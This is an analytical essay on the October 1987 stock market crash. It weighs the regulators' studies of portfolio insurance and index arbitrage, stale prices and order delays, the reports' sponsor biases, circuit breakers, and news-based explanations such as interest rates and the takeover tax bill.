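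The CFTC's staff used a short period themselves when they wrote about mutual funds. They pointed to one group of funds that sold 17.5 million shares in the first half hour on Monday, 34 per cent of all trading in that time. Comparing this with the 6 per cent for arbitrage exaggerates the funds' importance, because the arbitrage figure covers the whole day. Arbitrage was 12 per cent of trading in the first half hour. Over the whole day, the fund group sold 25.8 million shares, about 4 per cent of trading and less than arbitrage. The staff were still right about the opening, when this one group sold nearly twice as many shares as all the programs in the survey.

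They also compared the crash with 11 and 12 September 1986, when the Dow fell 4.6 and then 1.9 per cent. Index-related programs had accounted for about 17 per cent of New York trading on both days, and the SEC's staff had concluded that these strategies did not cause the declines. Arbitrage was smaller on 19 October 1987, both in shares and as a percentage. But the wider count of program selling was 89 million shares, more than twice the 42 million the SEC counted in 1986. Percentages are also a poor guide across days like these. Arbitrage fell from 13 per cent of trading on 14 October to 6 per cent on the 19th, even though arbitrageurs sold 9 million more shares, because everybody else was selling too. The effect of program selling as an amplifier depends on how much is sold compared with what buyers are willing to take, and none of these totals measures that.

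### Selling and prices, half hour by half hour

The CFTC's main evidence against the cascade theory is timing. The staff expected that if portfolio insurers' futures sales and arbitrageurs' stock sales had reinforced each other, both would have been heavy when prices fell most sharply. On 19 October, the two were usually not both heavy during the sharpest declines.

| | Futures sold by hedgers (contracts) | Stock sold by arbitrageurs (million shares) | Other program sales (million shares) | Futures price |
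|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11:00 to 11:30 | 4,000 | Under 2 | 4.9 | Rising |
| 11:30 to 12:00 | 1,600 | Under 2 | 3.1 | Falling sharply |
| 12:00 to 12:30 | 2,800 | 3.4 | 4.8 | Recovering |
| 1:00 to 2:00 | 4,500 | 8.5 | 13.1 | Falling |
| 3:00 to 3:30 | 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.8 | Falling steeply |

Hedgers sold most while the futures price was rising and least during one of the worst half hours of the day. The mismatch was more striking on Tuesday, when the futures price fell sharply between 11:00 and 11:30 a.m. even though hedgers bought about 5,400 contracts and sold only 2,900.

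This is good evidence against a feedback loop that kept strengthening until the close. In such a loop, the insurers would have sold more and more as prices dropped, and arbitrageurs would have passed more and more of that selling to New York. But by the middle of Monday afternoon, arbitrage had largely stopped and the insurers were selling no faster than before. Prices then fell faster than at any time since the morning, so something else was driving the decline.

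A mismatch in timing between portfolio insurers' selling and falling prices is weak evidence that the insurers did not lower prices, because prices also depend on buyers. In a hypothetical example, buyers between 10:30 and 11:00 will take 10 million shares at the going price, while insurers sell 6 million and everyone else sells 2 million, so the price rises. In the next half hour, buyers will take only 3 million, while insurers sell 4 million and everyone else sells 1 million, so the price falls. The insurers sold most while the price was rising, but without their selling it would have risen in the second half hour too. Steady selling lowers prices most when buyers withdraw, even if the selling was heavier earlier. The CFTC's staff partly conceded this when they wrote that persistent selling by insurers had eventually strained the capacity of buyers in the futures market.

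The staff learned from interviews that the insurers also chose when to sell. One pension fund stopped selling futures at about noon on Monday, although its model still signaled sales, because futures looked too cheap and its managers no longer trusted the reported stock prices. On later days it sold when the gap between futures and the index narrowed and stopped when the gap widened. A second fund ignored its model's signals for the same reason and sold some stock instead. Because such managers sell least when futures are weakest, their sales would tend to miss the worst falls even if every contract they sold pushed the price down.

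Other insurers had to stop selling. One manager reached the largest futures position the Chicago Mercantile Exchange allowed him and told his clients he could sell no more. One client, a large pension fund, decided to end its program but later told the manager to go on selling until futures covered half its portfolio. A smaller fund did most of the selling its model called for on Monday, then bought futures back on Tuesday, cutting its cover from about 85 per cent of the portfolio to 40 per cent. Like the task force, the CFTC's staff found that many firms had abandoned their programs or sold less than the programs required.

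The staff saw this as evidence against the cascade theory, which assumes that insurers keep selling whatever the price. Low futures prices did deter some of them from selling. But a manager who stopped selling futures might still sell stocks, as the General Motors fund did, and the staff noted that some managers did so because they had reached the Chicago exchange's limit. The limit may therefore have moved some selling to New York.

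The timing test misses those stock sales because it measures portfolio insurance mainly by futures sales. Between one and two o'clock, hedgers sold 4,500 futures contracts, worth a little over $500 million. Nearly all of the 13.1 million shares of "other" program sales in that hour were also portfolio insurance, and the shares were worth about $600 million at the average price of those in the General Motors pension fund's baskets. The staff had therefore left out roughly half of insurers' selling in the hour that looks most like a cascade, when insurance selling and arbitrage were both heavy and prices fell. The staff wrote that both strategies had been large at once only in the first hour of trading, but a full count adds this hour. It also strengthens the case against a cascade, because insurers sold about 5 million shares of stock between 10:30 and 11:00 and the market rose.

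The length of the interval also affects the result. The presidential task force treated 11:40 to 2:00 as one block and saw insurers selling while the Dow fell. The CFTC's staff divided the same period into half hours and saw that the selling and the Dow's fall did not move together. Half hours were probably too short for these data, since most of the recorded times were when firms entered orders, and the trades came later. In one half hour on 21 October, the hedgers' recorded buy orders came to 134 per cent of all the futures contracts traded, so some of those orders must have been filled afterwards.

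The CFTC's staff made another argument, which did not depend on timing within the day. If mechanical selling had pushed prices too low, they argued, prices should have rebounded once it stopped, but on 26 October the Dow closed only 55 points above its close on the 19th. The rebound was much larger on other dates. By the close on the 21st, the Dow had regained 289 of the 508 points it lost on the 19th, and on the 30th it stood 255 points above its close on the 19th. The staff were right that most of the month's loss was lasting, but a rebound of that size is consistent with the task force's view that mechanical selling had deepened the fall.

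### The other studies and their sponsors

Three more bodies reported that winter. Roberta Karmel, a law professor and former SEC commissioner who was then a director of the New York Stock Exchange, compared their reports. She named her comparison after *Rashomon*, Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give incompatible accounts of one crime. Grundfest (1988) reprinted it in *October 19*, a bibliography of the crash.

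The New York Stock Exchange had ordered Katzenbach's report before the crash. He noted that no major political or financial crisis had occurred on or just before 19 October, which made so large a fall harder to explain. He suggested that the futures market may have encouraged institutions to hold more stock than they otherwise would have, because they counted on being able to get out quickly. He also raised the idea of a basket of stocks that would trade as a single unit, which could have brought some of Chicago's business to New York.

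The Chicago Mercantile Exchange's panel of Merton Miller, Burton Malkiel, John Hawke and Myron Scholes found that index arbitrage had not played a major part and that futures had been a "net absorber of selling pressure". The CFTC's figures partly support this. Hedgers sold 32,700 contracts on the Monday and arbitrageurs bought 9,700, so arbitrage can have passed on at most about 30 per cent of that selling to New York. Other traders in Chicago took the rest. But trading volumes don't measure the effect Ruder described, in which very low futures prices discouraged buyers in New York.

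Miller's panel conceded that portfolio insurance had contributed to the selling. It expected that this would not happen again, because users had learned that they could not all sell at once without prices falling sharply.

The GAO, Congress's own investigative agency, avoided the dispute. Its *Financial Markets* (1988) attributed the crash to a combination of macroeconomic, political, psychological and trading factors. The GAO considered the precise effect of arbitrage and portfolio insurance open to debate, but thought it clear that the relationship between futures and stock prices had affected how investors saw events. It was firmer on matters closer to auditing, and criticised the New York exchange for not planning for days of 600 million shares and the SEC for supervising the exchange's computer systems too loosely.

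The studies' conclusions largely matched their sponsors' interests. New York's exchange and its regulator found fault with futures, Chicago's exchange and its regulator found little fault with them, and the one body with no market to look after declined to take a side. The regulators had power as well as reputation at stake. The SEC's commissioners voted three to two to ask for the final say on important questions involving index futures, which would have taken authority from the CFTC. The CFTC's staff saw no need for major changes to the regulatory system. Karmel wrote that "all of the after-the-crash studies are biased" and added that this did not make any of them wrong.

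The CFTC had an interest in protecting futures markets, which helps show where its study needs checking but does not make its account of the last hour of trading wrong. Its staff published half-hour tables that let anyone regroup the trades into different categories. The trade counts hold up well, and the slant is in the labels, the comparisons and the choice of what to include in the summaries.

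An institution's interests also predict its conclusions less well than the pattern suggests. The SEC had the same market to protect in 1986, when its staff attributed the size of the September decline to changed perceptions and said only that futures trading had helped to speed it up. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Study Says Market Has Become Even More Volatile Since the Crash* called the staff's proposals after the crash "relatively restrained". Grundfest, an SEC commissioner, disagreed with the agency's emphasis and said in a July 1988 speech that people had "dangerously and incorrectly" blamed program trading and futures. He guessed that better rules could have avoided 200 to 250 points of the fall by improving information and the capacity of the markets, but called the estimate "highly subjective, and easily refuted". The members of Miller's panel may have believed what they wrote, since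 an exchange that wants a friendly report can get one without influencing anyone's judgement by choosing economists who already think well of futures markets.

Comparing rival studies reveals only the biases that their sponsors don't share. Karmel observed that none of the reports held Congress or the administration responsible for the country's debts, and that the exchanges did not blame their own customers. The exchanges in Chicago and New York had mostly the same large customers. All the studies agreed that economic news had mattered, but this agreement is less trustworthy than it might seem, because no sponsor had much reason to examine the question further.

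### October 1989

The two regulators disagreed again over the market's fall on Friday 13 October 1989. The Dow lost 190 points, or 6.9 per cent, most of it after news that the financing for a buyout of United Airlines' parent company had collapsed. Both agencies analysed the trading in detail and, according to WatersTechnology's *SEC And CFTC Reports Clash Over October's Black Friday*, drew opposing conclusions from essentially the same data.

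Haste could explain some of the disagreement in 1987, when the staffs had to improvise a survey and report their findings within about three months. It explains the 1989 disagreement less well, because by then both agencies had done such a study once and knew each other's objections. The second disagreement makes it unlikely that better records of who traded what, and when, would have been enough to make the agencies agree, though it does not show which of them was right about either year.

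## Market fragmentation: delayed prices and broken links between New York and Chicago

On 19 October, many people sold, or refused to buy, because of the prices on their screens, and some of those prices were wrong. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms argued that stocks, index futures and index options were economically one market, and that much of the trouble happened because its parts stopped working together. There is strong evidence that Monday morning's prices were wrong, but it is much harder to show that the breakdown pushed stocks lower than they would otherwise have gone.

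### One market in three places

Shared customers and investment banks linked the three markets, as did hedging and payments. Some specialists in New York and many options dealers in Chicago hedged their own risks with futures, and money due from a sale in one market could pay for a purchase in another.

The task force thought portfolio insurers had wrongly treated Chicago as a separate pool of buyers, deep enough to take whatever they sold. But dealers there, like the specialists in New York, ended each day with small positions. For prices to hold, someone had to be willing to own more stock, directly or through futures. The task force called the apparent ease of selling an "illusion of liquidity" because a few investors could sell quickly at the going price, but many could not do so at once. This explains well why portfolio insurance failed its users, whatever share of the crash they caused.

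By Tuesday, even prices within a single market were inconsistent with one another. At 11:31 that morning, an option to sell the S&P 100 index at 250 opened at $75. At 11:54, an option to sell it at 185, which should have been worth much less, opened at $81. The index had moved by less than 2 per cent between those times.

### Friday's prices on Monday morning

A stock index uses the latest sale price of each share, however old that price is. Suppose an index averages two stocks that both closed at 100 on Friday. On Monday one opens at 90, and the other has so many sell orders that its specialist has not opened it yet. The index is then 95. Futures at 90 look five points too cheap, but anyone who sells the second stock will probably get only about 90 for it too.

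Many New York stocks had no current price early on October 19. *The MMI Cash-Futures Spread on October 19, 1987* (Bassett, France and Pliska, 1989) covers the Major Market Index, which consists of twenty large companies. Eight of them, including IBM and General Electric, did not trade in the first hour, and Exxon did not open until 11:23. On average, the eight opened about twice as far below Friday's close as the other twelve. The stocks with missing prices were therefore the ones that had fallen most, which made the reported index even more misleading.

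Acting on the false gap, arbitrageurs had entered about $250 million of market sell orders into DOT before the opening, planning to buy the matching futures later for less. When the specialists opened their stocks, the arbitrageurs found that they had sold at far lower prices than they had expected from the index. At about 10:50 they began rushing to buy futures. The futures price jumped above the index by 11:00, and stocks began their late-morning rally.

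Index arbitrage normally adds nothing to total selling, because each sale in New York comes with an equal purchase in Chicago. On Monday morning the arbitrageurs delayed the purchases, so for a while they were only selling. The task force did not estimate how far this moved prices, but its account explains the eleven o'clock rally, which the cascade theory alone does not, as well as some of the selling before it.

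The CFTC's staff measured how much of the futures discount came from delayed stock prices. For each day from 14 to 26 October, they built a substitute index from at least fifty S&P 500 stocks that had traded in at least 90 per cent of the day's five-minute intervals. At ten o'clock on the 19th, futures were 10 to 12 points below the reported index but almost level with the substitute. For the first half hour, when few stocks were trading steadily, the staff used a set of 29 and got the same result. On the morning of 22 October, the reported discount reached 63 points. About ten minutes later, futures were 32 points below the reported index and about 20 below the substitute, so part of that morning's discount was real.

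Other researchers confirmed the finding for Monday morning. Bassett and colleagues estimated the value of each unopened stock from the price movements of stocks already trading, and most of the discount disappeared. Lawrence Harris of the University of Southern California used another method in a study published in 1989, and the CFTC's staff called his results very similar to their own.

The staff concluded that the cascade theory had no trigger that morning because the discount on futures was illusory. They thought it improbable that sophisticated brokers would have sold heavily because of it. But by the staff's own trade counts, arbitrageurs accounted for 12 per cent of New York's volume in the first half hour, which is hard to explain if those brokers knew the discount was false. Bassett and colleagues, whose work was funded by a foundation of the Chicago Board of Trade, reason similarly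 to the staff. They write that the gap could have mattered only if investors saw a difference that did not exist, and call that assumption dubious. The assumption seems reasonable, since the false index was on every trader's screen that morning and could have led to real sales.

### Slow orders in the afternoon

Unopened stocks cannot explain the afternoon discount on futures, which had grown by early afternoon even though the stocks were trading. Each of the twenty companies in the Major Market Index traded in most minutes, yet futures were about 15 points below the index in the early afternoon and about 25 points below near the close. The CFTC's staff found that S&P 500 futures were also far below the staff's substitute index from about 1:30.

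Allan Kleidon of Stanford argued in *Arbitrage, Nontrading, and Stale Prices* that heavy volume and the New York exchange's procedures caused stocks to trade at out-of-date prices on an extraordinary scale. Investors often leave standing orders to buy a stock at a stated price. Suppose an investor has offered 50 for a share, the market has since dropped to 46, and the investor has not managed to cancel the order. The next seller gets 50, and the exchange reports 50 as the latest price. A stock can therefore trade every minute and still have an out-of-date price.

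Delays in DOT make this plausible. On Monday, firms sent orders for 396 million shares through the system. Some trading posts received them on mechanical printers, which could not keep up. Santoni reports in *The October Crash* (1988) that an order that normally took about two minutes to complete took 10 to 75 minutes at times during the panic. An arbitrageur who saw a 15-point gap at 1:30 could not know what price he would get for his stocks.

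Bassett and colleagues tested whether a short delay could explain the afternoon discount. For each minute, they compared every futures price with every index value within five minutes on either side and kept the smallest difference. This removed most of the discount between 1:00 and 2:30 but left a substantial one in the last hour. Widening the window to ten minutes on either side removed the last hour's discount too, except briefly at about 3:20 and just before the close.

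The ten-minute version is too loose because it can match two prices that are twenty minutes apart. Late on Monday the Dow was losing about four points a minute. In a steady fall at that speed, the method would hide any gap of up to 80 points, or 4 per cent, whatever its cause. The five-minute result is more useful because it suggests that for part of the afternoon New York prices were a few minutes behind Chicago's rather than moving independently.

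It remains uncertain how much of the late discount was real. If Kleidon is right, the CFTC's substitute index was also too high in the afternoon, because choosing frequently traded stocks does not correct for trades at old prices. But the staff found that earlier changes in the substitute index did not predict later ones, which counts against a long delay.

Kleidon and Whaley (1992), in *One Market?*, compared stocks, futures and options before and during the crash. They concluded that the links between the markets broke mainly because of an "antiquated mechanism" for processing stock orders. This puts more blame on the exchange's equipment than on any trading strategy, but inadequate printers and heavy basket trading both lengthened the queue of orders. The exchange had originally built DOT for small orders, and by two o'clock on Monday arbitrageurs and other basket traders had sold $3.2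 billion of stock through it.

### Blaming arbitrage for its presence and its absence

Arbitrage slowed on Monday, and on Tuesday the New York exchange barred brokers from using DOT for index arbitrage for their own accounts. That morning the futures price fell by about a quarter in two hours, while the index fell 12 per cent. At its lowest, the futures price implied a Dow of about 1,400, while the Dow itself was still above 1,700.

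The task force said that arbitrage hurt New York while it was running and hurt both markets when it stopped. An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for both claims to hold. Suppose that every $1 billion of extra selling, or of missing buying, lowers prices by 4 per cent in either market, and that portfolio insurers sell $3 billion of futures.

| | Fall in Chicago | Fall in New York |
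|---|---|---|
| No arbitrage, and New York ignores Chicago | 12% | 0% |
| Arbitrageurs move half the selling to New York | 6% | 6% |
| No arbitrage, and stock buyers hold back $2 billion | 12% | 8% |

Arbitrage harms New York if buyers there would otherwise have ignored the discount on futures, as in the first row. Without arbitrage, New York is harmed if buyers see futures 12 per cent down, expect stocks to follow, and wait, as in the third row. Both claims are true if buyers ignore a small discount but a large one deters more buying than the selling arbitrageurs would have added. They can be true at different hours of the same day, and the discount was in fact much larger in the afternoon.

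The task force believed that this had happened. Like Ruder, it thought a deep discount put buyers off stocks, which it called the "billboard" effect. But it never measured how much buying the discount had put off. It also conceded that arbitrage through a smoothly running DOT could not have carried all the selling that portfolio insurance required.

The events of Wednesday 21 October are hard to reconcile with the billboard argument. Arbitrage was still negligible, and by the CFTC's corrected measure futures opened almost as far below stocks as they had been on Tuesday afternoon. The reported index was so out of date that screens at first showed futures above it, but from about 11:15 the discount was visible to everyone. Prices nevertheless held fairly steady, the gap closed gradually over the day, and the Dow gained 187 points. Investors could evidently bring the two markets together without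 arbitrageurs, by buying whichever was cheaper. This had been harder on Tuesday, when many institutions lacked permission to buy futures and others feared that Chicago's clearing house, which collects from losing traders and pays the winners, would not pay. A discount without arbitrage may do serious harm only when buyers are already frightened.

### Looking for the cascade minute by minute

Santoni, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, thought that ordinary delays explained the negative basis without the cascade theory. In his example, investors lower their forecast of a company's dividend growth, which reduces the right price for its share from $17.50 to $12.88 and the right price for delivery in a year to $13.27. If the futures price adjusts at once but the last reported sale of the share was at, say, $15, the basis is −$1.73, even though no portfolio insurer has sold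 anything.

He then tested the theory on one-minute percentage changes in the S&P 500 index and its December future on 16, 19 and 20 October. If falling prices kept causing further falls, a drop in one minute should help to predict a drop in the next. Changes in the index did tend to continue in the same direction, for about two minutes on the 16th and five on the 20th. Both theories are consistent with this, because specialists had a duty to smooth price changes and the index contained old prices. Neither factor affected futures, and their changes were unpredictable except in Monday's first ninety minutes, when a fall tended to come before a rise rather than the further fall expected in a cascade.

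Santoni also tested whether past price changes in each market helped predict changes in the other. Past changes in futures prices improved predictions of the index, but not the reverse. The cascade theory requires each market to influence the other, so Santoni rejected it.

Santoni's own argument weakens this result. If the reported index was running several minutes behind, its past changes held only information that futures traders already had, so they would not have predicted futures prices even if falling stock prices were driving insurers to sell. The loop may also have been too slow for him to detect, since he looked back at most fifteen minutes, while some insurers ran their models only overnight and an arbitrageur's orders could take an hour to fill. And if traders expected the insurers to sell and marked futures down at once, the selling would have lowered prices without leaving a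 pattern to find. His tests are evidence against a cascade running from minute to minute, but they provide little evidence about a slower one.

His argument about the "missing arbs" does not depend on statistics, but the CFTC's half-hour counts largely support it. By his reading of the official reports, arbitrage had virtually ceased by about 1:30 on Monday, and the Dow then fell more than 300 points before the close. His time is slightly early, since arbitrageurs were still entering large orders until two, but most of the fall came later. The argument does not count against the billboard effect, because that effect concerns what happens when arbitrage stops.

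Santoni also doubted that portfolio insurers would have kept selling futures at 1:30, when selling stocks would have brought in $7,500 more per contract. That figure is based on the reported index, but a seller who sent stocks through DOT could not count on getting the reported price, and many insurers had no authority to sell stocks at all.

### Index stocks and the rest

The best evidence for selling pressure comes from a comparison of stocks on the New York Stock Exchange. Blume, MacKinlay and Terker, in *Order Imbalances and Stock Price Movements on October 19 and 20, 1987* (1989), separated the stocks in the S&P 500 from those outside it. On Monday the S&P stocks fell seven percentage points more than the others. In the first hour of trading on Tuesday, they recovered almost to the level of the others.

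Basket selling explains why stocks in the S&P index fell more than others and why the difference reversed overnight, because the baskets consisted mainly of S&P stocks. Bad news about interest rates or the dollar gives investors little reason to mark down a company more because it belongs to an index, and even less reason to reverse the difference overnight. Blume and colleagues also found that prices moved closely with the imbalance between buy and sell orders, both over time and across stocks.

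The seven-point gap between S&P 500 stocks and other stocks is about a third of the index's roughly 20 per cent fall on Monday. This could overstate or understate the effect of portfolio insurance. It leaves out any pressure that spread to stocks outside the index, and it includes sales by mutual funds and others who sold large companies because they were the easiest to sell. Old prices may also have widened the gap, since smaller companies trade less often and some of their closing prices could have been hours old. But if old prices had been the main cause, the other stocks should have fallen to meet the S&P stocks on Tuesday, and instead the S&P stocks rose.

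Faulty price signals best explain the futures discount and some of the arbitrage selling during Monday's first ninety minutes. Selling pressure best explains why index stocks fell further than others and recovered so quickly. The evidence supports both explanations for Monday's last two hours, when there was real selling pressure and traders could not tell what a stock was worth or when an order would go through. Neither explains the larger part of the loss, which affected stocks inside and outside the index alike and did not quickly reverse.

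### The remedies

The task force made five recommendations. One agency should coordinate the few rules that affect all three markets, and the task force thought the Federal Reserve was well qualified to do this. A single clearing system should replace the separate ones. The deposits required for futures should be consistent with those for stocks. Exchanges should record the time and final customer of every trade. The markets should also agree in advance on "circuit breakers", which are price limits or trading halts that apply in all of them at the same time.

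The clearing proposal follows closely from the diagnosis, more so than some of the others. On Monday, futures and options clearing houses called for $3 billion from their members, including firms whose losses in one market were offset by gains in another. On Tuesday, two firms waited until after three o'clock for $1.5 billion they were owed in Chicago, and the delay fed false rumours of failure.

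The case for higher deposits on futures is weaker. A professional trader needed $7,500 to take a $130,000 position in futures, compared with about $35,000 in stocks. The task force worried that the low deposits encouraged speculation, but the sellers it blamed most were pension funds protecting stock they already owned.

The New York exchange acted first and alone, closing DOT to program traders from 4 February 1988 whenever the Dow had moved more than 50 points from the previous close. This cut a link between the stock and futures markets whose failure the task force had just criticized, while futures kept trading. WatersTechnology's *Exchanges Ignore Brady Plea For Intermarket Coordination* cited the rule as an example of exchanges still making decisions without regard to one another. In October 1988, stock and futures exchanges agreed to coordinated halts of one hour if the Dow fell 250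 points in a day and two hours if it fell 400. The SEC and the CFTC remained separate, and no single agency received the powers the task force had proposed.

Santoni thought that reform without a reliable theory of panics was a "shot in the dark". This is a fair criticism of limits on program trading, which make sense only if program trading does harm, but it applies less to general trading halts. The case for those requires only that prices can move faster than people can process orders, update quotations and make payments, and nobody disputed that this had happened. If the cause was mechanical selling, a halt gives sellers time to find buyers. If it was bad news, a halt gives investors time to digest it. In either case, clerks can clear the backlog and banks can find out who is solvent. The task force added that the market had produced its own halts anyway. Santoni cites GAO figures showing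 that opening delays and halts in S&P 500 stocks averaged 51 minutes on Monday and 78 on Tuesday.

Those improvised halts are also the best argument for coordination, because Monday's false discount arose when New York's specialists kept their stocks from trading while Chicago traded. Kleidon and Whaley preferred to process orders faster, which would have reduced the problem without stopping anyone from trading. A halt traps investors who need to sell, and the prospect of one can make them sell sooner, as the rumour of a closure may have done on Monday afternoon.

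One small stock market already had circuit breakers in October 1987. *Stock Market Crashes and the Performance of Circuit Breakers* (1993) found that they reduced the initial loss and the imbalance of orders at the next day's opening, but did not affect how far prices fell in the long run.

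## Fundamentals: testing whether news caused the fall

Selling pressure and faulty prices leave the larger part of the loss unexplained. A change in what investors thought shares were worth could explain it, and several events that autumn gave them reason to reconsider.

Shares were already expensive in September, when the companies in the S&P 500 sold for about twenty times their yearly earnings. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms thought the August peak was hard to justify by past experience. Interest rates had been rising all year, which made bonds more attractive. After the trade figures of 14 October, traders expected a weaker dollar to raise American prices and put foreigners off American bonds, which would push interest rates still higher. The takeover bill gave investors less reason to pay extra for shares in companies that might receive a bid. For these reasons, an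 investor could decide to pay much less for shares regardless of what portfolio insurers were doing.

### Small revisions and large price changes

A standard formula for the value of a share is

P = D / (r − g)

where D is next year's dividend, r is the yearly return that investors require, and g is the rate at which they expect dividends to grow for ever. Suppose the dividend is 3 dollars, the required return 10 per cent and expected growth 7 per cent. The share is worth 3/0.03, or 100 dollars. If investors come to require 10.5 per cent and to expect growth of 6.6 per cent, it is worth 3/0.039, or about 77 dollars. Two revisions of half a percentage point or less have removed 23 per cent of the price, roughly what the Dow lost on 19 October.

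The revisions have to be permanent. If expected growth slips to 6.6 per cent for one year and then returns to 7, the share price falls by less than half of 1 per cent. A disappointing year for profits therefore can't cause a crash this way, but news about long-term interest rates or corporate taxes might. The effect is stronger when prices are high. A half-point rise in the required return lowers the price by about 8 per cent when r − g is 6 per cent, and by about 14 per cent when r − g is 3 per cent.

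Fortune applied a version of the formula, with earnings in place of dividends, to the week before the crash. The yield on thirty-year Treasury bonds rose from 9.92 per cent on Tuesday to 10.12 on Wednesday and 10.24 on Friday. With shares at twenty times earnings, the formula implies a fall in share prices of about 4 per cent on Wednesday and 6.4 per cent by Friday. The S&P 500 fell about 3 per cent on Wednesday and 10 per cent by Friday. He concluded that higher interest rates were a plausible trigger for that week's decline.

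The formula fits less well over a longer period. Bond yields had averaged below 9 per cent in August, so by 13 October it implied a fall of more than 15 per cent, but the Dow had dropped only about 8 per cent from its peak. Fortune suggested that investors had become more hopeful about earnings, which would have offset the higher rates. That may be right, but nobody can observe the growth that investors expect, so anyone can make the formula fit almost any price by adjusting expected growth afterwards.

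### Five announcements about a tax bill

Mitchell and Netter, in *Triggering the 1987 Stock-Market Crash*, tried to avoid this problem by looking at prices on days when investors received news about the tax bill. The bill would have stopped companies from deducting more than $5 million a year of interest on debt used to buy a majority of another company, and from deducting any interest on debt used for a hostile bid.

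Their example shows why this mattered to shareholders in takeover targets. A buyer pays $1 billion for a company and borrows 76 per cent of it at 10 per cent. Of the $76 million in annual interest, the buyer could no longer deduct $71 million. At a tax rate of 34 per cent, the extra tax is about $24 million a year, which is worth $241 million today if it continues for ever. The company is therefore worth 24 per cent less to the buyer. Since a bid typically raised the target's share price by 25 to 35 per cent, the bill threatened most of the gain.

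They found five moments when the bill's chances changed. Four came after the market closed, so investors could not trade on the news until the next morning. The last column of the table gives the return on a group of 15 to 17 companies that were takeover targets at the time, minus the return expected from the movement of the whole market.

| First trading day | News | Expected direction | S&P 500, per cent | Takeover stocks, beyond the market's move |
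|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Democrats on the House tax committee agree on the bill | Down | −2.95 | −1.43 |
| 16 October | The full committee approves it | Down | −5.16 | −5.25 |
| 29 October | The committee's chairman hints that he may weaken it | Up | +4.93 | +5.00 |
| 30 October | He says so formally | Up | +2.87 | +4.39 |
| 16 December | Negotiators drop most of the takeover provisions | Up | +2.17 | +1.79 |

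All ten movements have the expected sign. The adjustment in the last column uses the months before 14 October to estimate how much the takeover stocks usually moved when the index moved by 1 per cent. This partly answers Fortune's objection that takeover stocks are more volatile than others and would fall further in any decline. But a relationship estimated in calm months may not hold in a panic.

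Traders who specialized in takeover stocks also behaved as if the bill mattered. The New York Stock Exchange gave Mitchell and Netter the combined trades of twenty departments of such traders. In the first nine trading days of October, these departments bought an average of $1.28 of stock for each dollar they sold. The figure dropped to $0.69 on 14 October and averaged $0.46 from the 20th to the 28th. On the 29th, after the chairman's hint, it jumped to $0.98.

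The movements of the whole market are harder to interpret. The index's rise of 4.93 per cent was far larger than its typical daily move of about 1 per cent before the crash, but it came three days after a fall of 8.28 per cent, in weeks when large moves were common with or without news of the bill. Mitchell and Netter allowed for this by doubling their estimate of the variance, which raises the size of a typical daily move by only about two-fifths. When they instead used the volatility of the fifty trading days after 30 October, the market's moves on 14 and 30 October were no longer statistically significant. The chairman also retreated partly because of the crash, which investment banks had blamed on the bill when they lobbied him. His announcements therefore came when the market was already low and could have rebounded for other reasons.

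The timing of the falls is another difficulty. By eleven o'clock, after investors had had a night and ninety minutes of trading to react, the index was down only 1.39 per cent on 14 October and 1.18 per cent on the 16th. More than two-thirds of the two days' losses came later. Mitchell and Netter themselves cite research in which markets absorbed most economic news within an hour. The task force thought traders took time to see how serious the bill was, and reported that rumours of it had been going around for weeks. If so, investors had partly expected the bill, which makes its effect hard to date.

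16 December is the easiest of the five dates to interpret. The news reached the wires at 11:58 a.m., and the index rose 0.8 per cent in the next hour and 2 per cent between noon and the close. Oil prices fell the same day, but shares in oil producers rose almost as much as the rest of the market, so cheaper oil probably didn't cause the rise.

### Other news on the same days

On 14 October investors received the trade figures and the news of the bill within hours of each other. Mitchell and Netter tried to separate their effects by examining 21 monthly trade announcements from April 1987 to December 1988. For each per cent by which the deficit exceeded the forecast, the S&P 500 fell on average by about 0.07 per cent. Analysts had forecast a deficit of $15 billion for August and the figure was $15.68 billion, so the usual reaction would have been a fall of 0.3 per cent. The task force put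 the surprise at about $1.5 billion, which would still imply a fall of only 0.7 per cent.

The regression seems to leave most of Wednesday's decline to the tax bill, while the calculation from bond yields accounts for all of it without the bill. The results differ because bonds reacted unusually strongly to the trade figures that day, which an average of 21 announcements doesn't capture. The part of the decline that the regression doesn't explain reflects everything else that was unusual about 14 October, including the bond market, the bill and the insurers' selling, and one day's prices aren't enough to separate their effects.

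The tax explanation fits Friday 16 October better. There was no comparable economic surprise that day, and 16 of the 17 takeover stocks did worse than the market's fall would predict. But index options also expired on the Friday, Iran attacked an American-flagged tanker, and portfolio insurers were selling heavily. Sources disagree on whether interest rates fell. Mitchell and Netter report that they did, while Fortune reports that the thirty-year yield was still rising. Markets abroad fell little over the three days, which suggests an American cause, but this does not favour the tax explanation over the trade figures or portfolio insurance, which were also American.

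Fortune also doubted that a bill affecting a limited group of companies could move the whole market. Mitchell and Netter reply that the threat of a takeover keeps managers everywhere attentive to their shareholders. The S&P 500 lost $233 billion in value from 14 to 16 October. Mitchell and Netter cite the economist Michael Jensen's estimate that shareholders of target companies gained $346 billion from takeovers in the decade to 1986. If gains continued at that rate for ever, their present value would also be about $346 billion at a discount rate of 10 per cent. Unless the loss of discipline over managers was also very costly, the bill could explain the whole three-day loss only if investors were sure it would pass and expected it to destroy two-thirds of all future gains. Mitchell and Netter claim only that the bill caused part of the decline, which is much easier to believe.

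### From Friday to Monday

The economist Kenneth French asked what new information could have reduced the value of American companies by more than 20 per cent on 19 October. The weekend press had speculated that the Federal Reserve would raise its discount rate, the rate it charges banks on loans, and American forces attacked an Iranian oil platform at about seven on Monday morning. Neither looks large enough to explain the fall.

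Mitchell and Netter agree that no weekend news could account for Monday's crash. They connect the bill to the crash through the market's fall over the three preceding trading days. That was the first fall of more than 10 per cent in three days or fewer since May 1940, when German tanks broke through the French lines. They put the probability that the two declines were unrelated at close to zero. They suggest that the earlier fall left portfolio insurers with stock still to sell, encouraged others to sell before them, and frightened investors by its size.

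The two declines were surely related, but the first may not have caused the second. Rising interest rates, or a growing sense that shares were overpriced, could have driven both. If the first decline did lead to the second, it did so through the portfolio insurers and the people watching them. On this account, news triggered the fall and portfolio insurance helped amplify it, which is close to the task force's view.

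The bill's later history also suggests that it can't explain the whole fall. Most of the takeover provisions were gone by 16 December, but the Dow was still some 500 points below its 13 October level. If the bill alone had been holding prices down, they should have recovered.

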